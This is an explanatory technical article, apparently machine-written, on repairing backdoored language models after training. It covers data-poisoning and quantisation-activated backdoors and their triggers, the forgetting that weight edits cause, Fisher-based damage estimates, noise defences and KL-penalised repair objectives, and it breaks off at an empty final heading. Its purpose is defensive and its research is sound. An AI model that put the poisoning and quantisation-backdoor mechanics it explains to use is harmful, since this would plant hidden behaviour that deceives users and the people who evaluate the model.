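# Removing a backdoor from a model's weights without erasing its general abilities

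## Backdoors, weight repair and forgetting: what the reader needs to know

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. It reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Together, these probabilities are the model's output distribution for that text. No one can tell from the weights what a model will do on every input, so an attacker can hide a backdoor in them. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is usually a trigger, an input pattern such as an odd phrase in the prompt.

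### What a backdoor does, and who has to deal with it

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A backdoored model wrote coherent text until the trigger appeared, and gibberish after it. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

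Gibberish is a convenient stand-in because researchers can measure it during training. Other backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or write insecure code. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted one that makes the model reply "You are stupid!" whatever the user asks, and another that inserts a secret key into computer code. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the backdoor behaviour appears. Across six such attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the ASR averaged 99.5% with the trigger in the prompt and 1.25% without it. A tester who never types the trigger therefore sees a normal model, which is why Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor.

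A developer can try to stop an attack of this kind during training, by screening the training examples or watching for ones that the model learns suspiciously fast. Both methods require the training data and control over the training run, and most users have neither. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Other people fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset) and upload the result, often to a public hub such as Hugging Face. These versions circulate without their training data, as Kim and colleagues point out, so people who download them have little more than the weights.

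The remaining defence is post-hoc, meaning that it repairs the finished model. A defender who is certain that a model is compromised could also discard it. Repair is worthwhile when the model has abilities that are hard to find elsewhere, or when the defender only suspects a backdoor and wants a precaution that won't harm a clean model.

### The defender's aims and resources

Kim and colleagues state the task formally. Let x be an ordinary prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Let p(· | x) stand for the probabilities that the received, backdoored model gives to all possible responses to x, and let p′ stand for the same thing after the repair. The defender wants two things:

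- p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x): the repaired model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent.
- p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x): the repaired model answers an ordinary prompt as it did before.

The right-hand side of both lines is the backdoored model's own behaviour on prompts without the trigger, so the definition does not require a copy of the model from before the attack, which the defender rarely has. A low ASR is not enough to meet the first aim, because a repaired model that output a blank line for every triggered prompt would have an ASR of zero without matching that behaviour.

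It is hard to remove a backdoor while preserving the model's general abilities, though either is trivial alone. Setting every weight to zero removes any backdoor, and leaving the model untouched preserves every ordinary answer. Researchers usually check whether general abilities have survived by measuring utility, meaning how well the model does ordinary tasks. A common test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

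Which repairs are possible depends on what the defender has to work with, and papers differ a good deal on this.

Knowing the trigger helps the defender most, because they can then build triggered prompts, compare the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, and test whether a repair worked. One simple repair is to insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give the ordinary answers anyway. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger and where in the prompt it goes, but has no clean model and none of the original training data.

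The assumption that the defender knows the trigger is a strong one, although less far-fetched than it used to be. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found a token of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights statistically, without running the model. However, those backdoors were in two small models, and one token is not the whole phrase. Another approach is to let the suspect model generate text freely, in case it outputs the trigger it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor tied to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

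A clean reference model is a trusted model without the backdoor. CleanGen, one of the defences that Kim and colleagues review, uses such a model while the suspect model generates text, replacing suspicious tokens with ones from the reference model. The difficulty is that a defender who had a clean model with all the same abilities would use it instead of the suspect one.

A few clean examples are much easier to get, since there are public collections of harmless prompts and answers. The defender can fine-tune the model on them or use them as a calibration set, a small set of harmless inputs for fitting or constraining a repair. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the results are less dependable. For example, CROW fine-tunes on clean data with a penalty that keeps activity similar from one layer to the next. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it reduced the average ASR to 5% on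 Gemma-3-4B but left it at 63% on Qwen3-4B, a model of about the same size.

A defender who has no prompts can still alter the weights blindly, for instance by adding random noise, but cannot check whether this removed the backdoor or preserved the model's general abilities.

When researchers choose a method's settings, they sometimes use information that the defender is assumed not to have. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, present QVec, a repair for models compressed by rounding their weights. They assume the defender has no trigger and no knowledge of the attack. Yet their procedure tries several strengths of correction and, among those that preserve accuracy, keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR), which can't be computed without examples of the attack. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, object that a real defender may not know which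 malicious behaviour to test for, and they require every setting to be fixed in advance. Their objection seems right, and it applies to any defence whose settings depend on attack results.

### Catastrophic forgetting and other damage

Changing a network's weights for one purpose can destroy what it learned for another. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989. In their best-known experiment, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a small network on 17 sums with a one in them (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with a two in them. Within five trials of the new sums, its score on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten, it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the old sums right.

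People also forget, but gradually. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood (1959), volunteers who learned new partners for a list of nonsense syllables lost the old pairings bit by bit. The network's loss was so abrupt that McCloskey and Cohen called it catastrophic, and the effect is now known as catastrophic forgetting. French attributes it to such networks storing everything they learn in a single set of shared weights. This sharing also lets the network generalise to new inputs, so designers cannot simply remove it.

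Current language models still forget in this way. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. At the end, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if each fact had been taught by repeating a single statement in two formats, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples. How well the model remembered an earlier fact depended on the training data for the later facts, while how it had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference.

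They also found that a forgotten fact can leave traces. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact but still gave a raised probability to the sentence stating it, with a median of 69% of the original rise remaining. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone, and the same caution is sensible with backdoors. An ASR of zero shows only that the behaviour did not appear in the test, and traces of it may remain in the weights.

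In all these experiments, the damage came from training on new data, which rewards the new answers and does nothing to preserve the old ones. A repair can also do harm without any training, because adding noise to the weights, setting some of them to zero or subtracting a computed quantity from them alters values that other abilities depend on. Seo and colleagues tested random noise and QVec, a subtraction method, on compressed copies of Gemma-2-2B. The noise lowered the MMLU score from 48.2% to 45.5%, and QVec lowered it to 36.8%. Noise ten times weaker did not lower it.

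The literature on backdoor repair tends to use "catastrophic forgetting" for damage from both further training and direct weight edits, but the defender's options differ. If training causes the loss, the defender can mix old examples in with the new ones, which is called rehearsal, or train more gently. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes backdoors by further training and keeps that training gentle with a low learning rate (the size of each training step). The resulting models showed no collapse in general ability on MMLU and two other benchmarks. A direct edit involves no training to adjust, so the defender can only choose a smaller edit or a different one.

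### Measuring a change in the outputs

Benchmark scores catch only part of what a repair does. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored copies of Gemma-3-4B on clean examples, average benchmark performance improved slightly, by 0.77% in relative terms. The probabilities behind the answers had moved a good deal all the same. To measure such movement, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which tells how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

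KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes i and ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no. Before the repair it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. After the repair the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

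"Yes" is the more likely answer both times, so a test based only on the model's top choice shows no change. But a user who samples answers according to the model's probabilities will get "no" four times in ten instead of one in ten.

The order of the two distributions matters: swapping them in the example gives about 0.311, because the formula then weights each discrepancy by the probabilities after the repair. In a language model, the outcomes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and researchers average the divergence over many positions in many responses. Kim and colleagues put the backdoored model first and the repaired one second, and use only prompts without the trigger. For Gemma-3-4B, the average divergence was 0.54 after clean fine-tuning and 0.03 after their own method, which edits the weights directly. These averages cover only the prompts the researchers chose, so a repair may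 still have changed the model's answers on other subjects.

### Quantisation and the backdoors that depend on it

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights to a small set of values, so that each weight takes only 8 or 4 bits. Four bits can represent at most 16 values. The model before rounding is called the full-precision model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, give the recipe that several popular methods share. The method divides the weights into blocks and finds the largest weight in each block, ignoring the sign. It divides every weight in the block by that number, which puts them all between −1 and 1, and replaces each result with the nearest value on a fixed grid. When the model runs, it multiplies the grid values by the same number again. Here is a block of three weights, with a coarse grid of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1:

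| Original weight | Divided by 0.80 | Nearest grid value | Scaled back | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

The last column is the rounding shift, which Yang and colleagues write as δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the original weights and Q(W) is the rounded ones. In a model that nobody has tampered with, these shifts slightly reduce accuracy and have no other noticeable effect. Rounding needs no data and little computing power, so many people download a full-precision model and round it on their own machines. The weights they run are then different from the weights that somebody checked.

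A quantisation-conditioned backdoor exploits that gap by staying dormant at full precision and becoming active when the weights are rounded. In the version Yang and colleagues define, the full-precision model answers correctly with or without a trigger in the input, but the rounded model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The language-model attacks that Seo and colleagues study need no trigger in the input, because rounding alone activates the backdoor. One attack was meant to make Gemma-2-2B refuse harmless requests. The model refused 0.45% of them at full precision and all of them after quantisation.

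For these backdoors, the defender wants the rounded model to behave as the full-precision model does. The attacker needed the full-precision model to look harmless, so the defender can use its behaviour as a clean reference, even though the attacker tampered with its weights. Victims of an ordinary backdoor lack such a reference. Running the full-precision model would avoid the backdoor, but it would also give up the memory savings from quantisation.

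## Why a change that breaks a backdoor can also erase knowledge

A post-hoc repair changes weights that the model also uses for its ordinary answers, so it can harm those answers too. The harm depends on which weights change and in what combination, because a network can tolerate large changes to some weights and only tiny changes to others. For small changes, a standard result in statistics estimates this harm as a KL divergence. By this estimate, two repairs that break the same backdoor can do very different amounts of harm. The estimate also helps explain why adding random noise, the simplest repair, is difficult to do safely.

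### The cost of a small change

The model from the earlier example answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Suppose it has a single weight w, equal to the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", so w = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197. A repair adds a small number d to w.

When w rises slightly, the log-probability of "yes" rises 0.1 times as fast as w, and the log-probability of "no" falls 0.9 times as fast. The average of these two slopes, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is

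0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.

The slopes always cancel in this way, because the probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the weight is. The KL divergence therefore contains no term proportional to d, and for small changes the term in d² dominates. Its coefficient is half the average squared slope:

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, so KL ≈ ½ × 0.09 × d².

Statisticians call the average squared slope the Fisher information. To check the formula, suppose the repair lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.89, which requires d ≈ −0.106. The formula gives a divergence of 0.00051, and the exact value is 0.00052.

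The same reasoning works for a model with many weights. Let W be the list of all its weights, d the list of changes to them, and p(y; W) the probability of output y. For small changes,

ln p(y; W + d) ≈ ln p(y; W) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g lists the slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight, and H is a table of its curvatures. The KL divergence is the average of ln p(y; W) − ln p(y; W + d) over outputs drawn from the original model. The slopes average to zero, as before. The average of H is −F, where F is the average of ggᵀ, the table of products of every pair of slopes. This leaves

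KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly one weight alone affects the outputs, and the other entries cover pairs of weights. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) interprets F as measuring each weight's importance, in proportion to how much a slight change in that weight alters the predictions. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters for large changes, but *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) shows that both orders lead to the same formula for small ones.

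In a language model, F is an average over prompts as well as outputs, so it depends on the choice of prompts. If the prompts contain no French, a weight that matters only for French will look unimportant under F.

For a model with two billion weights, the whole matrix would have four billion billion entries, which is too many to write out. Practical methods approximate it, often by keeping only the diagonal. Even the averages take a lot of computation, because the exact definition requires outputs drawn from the model itself. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) instead uses the labels recorded in a dataset, a common shortcut called the empirical Fisher. The slopes then no longer average exactly to zero, which makes the estimate rougher.

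The formula also fails for large changes, because the derivation drops every term beyond d². When the repair in the earlier example lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, d was −1.79. The formula gives a divergence of 0.144 for that change, but the true value is 0.226. For an equally large change in the opposite direction, the formula gives 0.144 again, but the true value is 0.092. A defender can use the formula to compare small edits, but can't reliably predict the effect of a large one with it.

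### Cheap and expensive ways to break the same backdoor

Suppose a model has two weights that do not interact, so F is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. Measured by F, a change to the first weight affects the outputs 100 times as much as an equal change to the second. Suppose also that a backdoor breaks once the weights have moved 0.1 along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, this happens when (d₁ + d₂)/√2 reaches 0.1, however the change is split between them.

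| Repair | Change to sensitive weight | Change to insensitive weight | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move straight along u | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.25 |
| Cheapest edit that breaks the backdoor | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about ±0.1 | about ±0.1 | 0.5 on average |

Moving straight along u changes both weights equally and raises the loss by ½ × (100 × 0.071² + 1 × 0.071²) ≈ 0.25, almost all of it from the sensitive weight.

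The least damaging edit makes nearly the whole change in the insensitive weight. To find it, the defender minimises the damage, ½(100d₁² + d₂²), while keeping d₁ + d₂ at 0.141, the sum needed to break the backdoor. The minimum is where 100d₁ = d₂, because shifting a little more of the change from one weight to the other no longer reduces the damage there. This edit does about 0.01 of damage, roughly a twenty-fifth as much as moving along u. It is also longer, at 0.14 against 0.10, so the size of an edit alone is a poor guide to the damage it does. For any invertible F and any required shift c along u, the lowest possible damage is ½c²/(uᵀF⁻¹u).

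Noise treats both weights alike. If each dᵢ is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation s, the products of different changes average to zero and each squared change averages to s². The expected cost is therefore

½ s² × (F₁₁ + F₂₂ + …) = ½ s² tr(F),

where tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. In the example this is ½ × 0.01 × 101 ≈ 0.5. Noise disturbs every sensitive weight in the model, including those that have nothing to do with the backdoor. It may also fail to break it: the noise moves the weights along u by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, so it reaches the required shift in only about 16% of draws.

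In this example, an edit can break the backdoor with little damage to the ordinary outputs only because the backdoor depends partly on an insensitive weight. If it depended on the sensitive weight alone, every edit that broke it would do at least 0.5 damage to the ordinary outputs, whatever method was used. The defender of a real model usually knows neither u nor the required shift, so they can't tell in advance which case applies. They can estimate how sensitive the ordinary outputs are to each weight, and some repairs add a penalty based on that estimate to steer the edit towards insensitive weights.

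An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that direction matters in a real network too. Their method subtracts a multiple α of the rounding shift from the weights before quantising them. As a control, they shuffled the values of that correction within each layer, which changes its direction but not its length. The original correction worked best with α between 0.2 and 0.4. The shuffled one reached its lowest attack success rate at about 0.8 and was less effective. If the model were equally sensitive to both directions, a correction two to four times as long would do four to sixteen times as much damage, because the damage grows with the square of the length.

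### What happens when defenders add noise

To use Gaussian noise as a defence, the defender adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each weight. The only setting is the curve's standard deviation, s. This method needs no data or training, so researchers often include it as a baseline.

Noise is particularly useful against quantisation-conditioned backdoors. Each weight has an interval of full-precision values that round to the same grid value. The attacker makes the full-precision model look harmless by moving its weights within these intervals, which leaves the malicious rounded model unchanged. Adding noise before rounding pushes some weights out of their intervals, so they round to different grid values and the rounded model is no longer the one the attacker built. The amount of noise needed depends on the width of the intervals. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which attacks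 the popular GGUF family of compressed formats, also measured the intervals for two simpler formats on Qwen2.5-3B. The average width was about 0.0007 for an 8-bit format and 0.007 for a 4-bit one.

Egashira and colleagues tested the defence in 2024 on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They had attacked it so that it wrote secure code at full precision and vulnerable code after 8-bit rounding. These are the results for the rounded model at each noise level, with HumanEval as a test of programming and TruthfulQA as a test of questions that people often get wrong:

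| Noise level s | Code without detected vulnerabilities | HumanEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% | 36.9% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% | 17.7% |

Noise at 0.001 removed the attack, and both ability scores rose because the malicious rounded model had been somewhat worse than the full-precision one. Noise at 0.0001 left most of the vulnerabilities in place. At 0.01 the noise ruined the model, but the security score was still excellent because it measures the share of programs in which an analysis tool finds no vulnerability, and a program can pass that check without working. Egashira and colleagues warned that the effects of noise beyond benchmark scores were unknown and needed study before anyone built it into quantisation software.

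In *Mind the Gap*, the best level varied more between models than between compression formats. It was 0.001 for both Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, but Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001 and was already losing ability at 0.001.

The amount of damage can still depend heavily on the format. Yang and colleagues tested a Gemma-2B model that had been attacked so that it inserted a brand name into its answers. With noise of 0.001, the brand name almost disappeared in all three formats they tested. The MMLU score fell from 39.3% to 37.9% in an 8-bit format and from 35.5% to 35.0% in a 4-bit format called FP4. In NF4, another 4-bit format, it fell from 38.9% to 30.7%, not far above chance.

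The same paper has the widest set of noise tests, on image classifiers. The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, so guessing scores 10% and 0.5% respectively. Yang and colleagues used the attack that Egashira and colleagues had developed for language models and an older one called Qu-ANTI-zation. The table below shows a selection of the 8-bit results, and each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the ASR.

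| Network and data | Attack | No noise | s = 0.0001 | s = 0.001 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Egashira | 94.3 / 97.5 | 94.1 / 7.9 | 94.0 / 6.8 | 89.5 / 43.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation | 90.2 / 98.2 | 90.7 / 98.2 | 92.2 / 65.3 | 92.2 / 25.6 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Qu-ANTI-zation | 58.8 / 99.7 | 58.9 / 98.8 | 59.2 / 4.9 | 3.3 / 96.3 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | Egashira | 49.7 / 98.0 | 48.0 / 12.0 | 48.1 / 6.5 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
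| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | Qu-ANTI-zation | 46.8 / 97.5 | 47.7 / 89.4 | 46.8 / 54.7 | 0.8 / 99.4 |

MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet lost its knowledge abruptly as the noise increased. Under the Egashira attack, noise of 0.001 lowered its accuracy only from 49.69% to 48.12%, but noise of 0.01 lowered it to 1.34%. The attack success rate (ASR) at the higher noise level was 0.61%, which would look like a complete success if nothing else were measured. Under Qu-ANTI-zation, noise of 0.01 also destroyed the network's accuracy, yet the ASR was 99.42%. The ruined classifiers probably gave nearly the same label to every image. The ASR would then be close to 100% if that label happened to be the attacker's and close to zero otherwise, whether or not the backdoor survived.

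Adding more noise to the weights does not reliably weaken a backdoor, even when the network still works. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the Egashira attack, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.77% at a noise level of 0.001 to 43.07% at 0.01, where accuracy was still 89.45%. This is possibly because noise has no preferred direction, so more of it can also push weights towards the malicious behaviour. Under Qu-ANTI-zation, the same architecture and data gave a lower ASR at 0.01 than at 0.001.

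Noise was less effective against the 4-bit versions. For the Egashira attack, noise of 0.0001 reduced the ASR of the five 8-bit networks to between 7.9% and 51.5%, but the 4-bit networks still had an ASR between 84.6% and 97.9%. This fits the mechanism, because a coarser grid has wider intervals, so the same noise pushes fewer weights out of them. Against 4-bit Qu-ANTI-zation, the lowest ASR at any noise level on any network was 31.3%, and that network's accuracy had fallen to 3.1%.

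### Why no noise level is safe in advance

Noise has to be strong enough to break the backdoor and weak enough to spare the rest of the model. If the defender accepts a divergence of up to K, the formula limits s to at most √(2K/tr(F)). For the two-weight model and K = 0.1, that limit is about 0.045. Noise at this level moves the weights far enough along u to break the backdoor in only about one draw in eighty, so practically no level is both safe and effective. Real quantisation-conditioned backdoors are probably easier to break with noise, since they depend on where a great many weights land after rounding. Results from the 4-bit image classifiers suggest that for these backdoors too, there is sometimes no workable level.

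A defender can find the upper limit without knowing the attack, by gradually adding noise and measuring the model's ordinary performance. The limit will differ between models, partly because the same amount of noise disturbs a layer more when its weights are small. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) quantifies this effect for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For small changes, the rise in perplexity is approximately a sum over layers. Each layer contributes the squared size of its change divided by the squared size of its weights, multiplied by a constant specific to that layer. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that this result assumes the changes are small and training has reached an optimum, where the rise in perplexity has no term proportional to the change.

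For random noise, that relative size is s²/r², where r is the typical size of a weight in the layer. With s = 0.001, it is 0.0025 if r is 0.02, and 0.0004 if r is 0.05. The same noise therefore does about six times as much damage in the layer with smaller weights, before accounting for the constants. Scaling the noise to the typical weight size in each layer would correct for r, but the defender would still have to measure the constants for each model.

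The lower limit is harder to set because it depends on the attack. Interval widths help a little, since a defender can calculate them from the weights and the rounding format. But the best noise level differed by a factor of ten between the two attacks on ResNet-18, even though the architecture, data and number of bits were the same. Seo and colleagues saw the same problem in language models, where noise of 0.01 severely reduced utility and noise of 0.0001 left an ASR of up to 47.56%. Noise of 0.001 worked well against most of the attacks they tried, but against one that plants extreme values among the weights, it lowered the average ASR only from 68.17% to 58.67%. An extreme value stretches the rounding grid for its whole block, which widens the intervals and probably makes noise of 0.001 too small to have much effect.

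Adding as much noise as the model can tolerate would require no knowledge of the attack, but stronger noise doesn't always suppress the backdoor better. In the ResNet-18 result at 0.01, the backdoor was more active after the stronger noise than after the weaker noise. To choose a noise level with confidence, a defender has to measure the attack success rate (ASR), which requires examples of the attack that they are assumed not to have.

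Benchmarks also give little warning that a change to the weights is nearing the upper limit. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, along random directions and tracked their scores for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. The scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. Within that distance, the models often worded their answers differently but still got them right. Measures based on the probabilities that a model gives to its answers changed smoothly throughout, as expected from the quadratic formula.

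The range of noise levels that left scores flat varied with the model and the skill. In the Llama and Qwen models, programming failed at lower noise levels than general knowledge did, and in the Mistral model, safety failed at lower levels than general knowledge. A defender who checks only MMLU, a test of general knowledge, could therefore choose a noise level that destroys the model's ability to write programs. The flat range was also wider in larger models, and in a model with half a billion weights, scores declined gradually.

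A model that survives random noise may still fail under another edit of the same size. Chen and colleagues used optimisation to search for the most harmful direction, and every skill collapsed at the shortest distance they tried. The Fisher matrix explains the difference. Random directions average over all the sensitivities in the model, so in a network with billions of weights, a few extremely sensitive directions hardly affect the result. An edit along one of those directions does the full damage. This is a concern for repairs that subtract a computed quantity or remove chosen parts of a network, because their directions are not random.

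Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for every direction, but it covers only very short edits. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise of 0.003. This lets them guarantee a minimum score for any edited version of the model, provided the user adds fresh noise of the same strength to the edited weights. The guaranteed score is 0.61 for an edit with a total length of 0.003, and 0.04 for one with a length of 0.009. Noise of 0.001 on each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 84. The guarantee is therefore no use for repairs of that size, even though most of them may be harmless in practice.

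Quantisation slightly changes nearly every weight, so it might remove an ordinary backdoor by accident. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), quantising backdoored models that process both images and text mostly either left the backdoor working or ruined the models' behaviour on clean inputs.

### How small changes add up

A defender who is unsure whether a repair worked may apply more. Each may be harmless alone, but the combined damage to the model's general abilities can grow faster than the number of repairs. If the same change d is made k times, the total change is kd, and the estimated damage is k² times that of a single change. If the changes are unrelated, so that the cross terms in dᵀFd cancel, the damage is only k times as large. A hundred small repairs can thus do 100 to 10,000 times as much damage as one, depending on how much they overlap.

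The best measurements of this come from model editing, in which researchers change individual facts by altering the weights directly. Like backdoor removal, these edits aim to change one behaviour and leave everything else as it was. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) applied thousands of edits in sequence to three language models and tracked the total size of the weight change, the success of the edits and the MMLU score.

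They compared two ways of computing each edit. In the simpler one, each new edit ignores the earlier ones. In the other, it treats the facts already edited as further knowledge to preserve, which reduces the overlap between edits. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

| Number of edits | Earlier edits protected | Successful edits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | 79.7% | 57.0% |
| 300 | Yes | 96.8% | 60.1% |
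| 2,000 | No | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2,000 | Yes | 95.6% | 59.8% |

The MMLU figures are macro-F1 scores, which average the model's performance over the four answer letters. A model that always picks the same letter gets about 10% on this scale, so a score of 10.0% suggests that the model's answers no longer depend on the questions. When each edit was made without accounting for the others, the total weight change grew at an increasing rate, and the collapse came once that change was large. Liu and colleagues prove that protecting earlier edits keeps the total change smaller, assuming that no edit works against another.

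Several other ways to keep the total change small, such as weakening every edit or discarding its smallest entries, slowed the growth in tests, but the edits also became less successful. A defender who shrinks each repair faces the same problem, since a weaker repair is more likely to leave the backdoor in place.

The protection also stopped working when the edits had too much in common. Editing methods usually tie a new fact to the last word of its subject, which differs from one fact to the next. When Liu and colleagues instead tied the edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common one such as "is", the MMLU score fell to 49.5% after 300 edits and 10.0% after 2,000, even with earlier edits protected.

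One family of editing methods tries to avoid damaging existing knowledge at all by allowing only changes that have no effect on the outputs for that knowledge. In the formula, these are directions in which dᵀFd is zero. Liu and colleagues found that real models have practically no such directions, so existing methods treat measured sensitivities below a small threshold, such as 0.02, as zero. Every edit then disturbs the old knowledge slightly, and the disturbances accumulate. AlphaEdit, one of these methods, had a success rate of 97.3% over 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, but zero after 5,000. When Liu and colleagues restored a penalty for disturbing old knowledge and also protected the earlier edits, the model still scored 59.0% on MMLU after 5,000 edits and 57.4% after 10,000.

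## Constraining the repair so that ordinary outputs stay the same

A repair that minimises only the backdoor behaviour does nothing to protect the rest of the model, so the defender can add a measure of damage to the quantity that the repair minimises. Methods differ in whether they measure the model's outputs, weights or internal activations. One method instead rewards distance from the weights the defender received.

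### A removal term and two penalties

Let W₀ be the weights of the received model and W the weights after the repair. Many repairs minimise some version of

L(W) = R(W) + λ × average KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p_W(· | x)) + (μ/2) × ‖W − W₀‖²,

where p₀ and p_W are the output distributions before and after the repair, the average runs over the calibration set, and ‖W − W₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

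The removal term R(W) is low when the backdoor no longer works. If the defender knows the trigger, R can be the training loss for ordinary answers to triggered prompts. Otherwise, the defender needs a substitute for that loss.

The KL term measures how much the outputs on harmless inputs have changed. It lets the weights change a great deal as long as those outputs stay the same. The distance term limits how much the weights themselves change. It needs no data, so it gives some protection to abilities that the calibration set misses, but it treats all weights as equally important.

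The defender chooses the strengths λ and μ. If they are too small, the repair can ruin ordinary answers for a slight gain against the backdoor. If they are too large, the total loss is lowest when the model, including its backdoor, stays almost unchanged.

The earlier two-weight model shows both effects. Its outputs are 100 times as sensitive to one weight as to the other, and its backdoor breaks once the weights have moved 0.1 along u. Let R be half the squared shortfall from that shift, and apply one penalty at a time:

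| Penalty | Strength | Share of the required shift | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 | 98% | 0.01 |
| KL | 1 | 34% | 0.001 |
| Distance | 0.01 | 99% | 0.25 |
| Distance | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |

At a strength of 1, both penalties leave the backdoor working. At 0.01, both allow almost the whole shift, and the defender could make up the rest by aiming slightly past the point where the backdoor stops working. But the repair does roughly 25 times as much damage under the distance penalty, which penalizes equal changes to the two weights equally even though one is more sensitive.

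### Which distribution comes first

The formula above puts the original model first, which is known as forward KL. Reverse KL puts the repaired model first. The order matters for large changes, because the two versions penalise different mistakes. Suppose a model has two good answers to a prompt, A and B, and a bad one, C:

| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
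| Original | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair that loses B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Repair that adds C | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

Forward KL penalises the loss of a good answer more heavily, while reverse KL penalises the new bad answer more. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the difference in the same way: forward KL penalises a model for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, and reverse KL discourages text to which the reference gives low probability.

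Forward KL seems the better fit for a defender who mainly worries that the model will lose abilities. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls it the standard choice in unlearning, a neighbouring field that removes chosen knowledge from trained models. But usage is less settled than that suggests, since *CALIBURN* (2026) writes a widely used unlearning penalty as reverse KL, though both papers credit the same 2024 work by Maini and colleagues.

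There is little direct evidence on which direction of KL divergence preserves more of a model's ordinary behavior. In simulations, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training with forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL when the starting distribution had a single peak, but more when it had several, a case the paper describes as closer to practice. However, these simulations used KL to learn a new task, not to keep a repaired model close to the original.

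### Using the backdoored model as the reference

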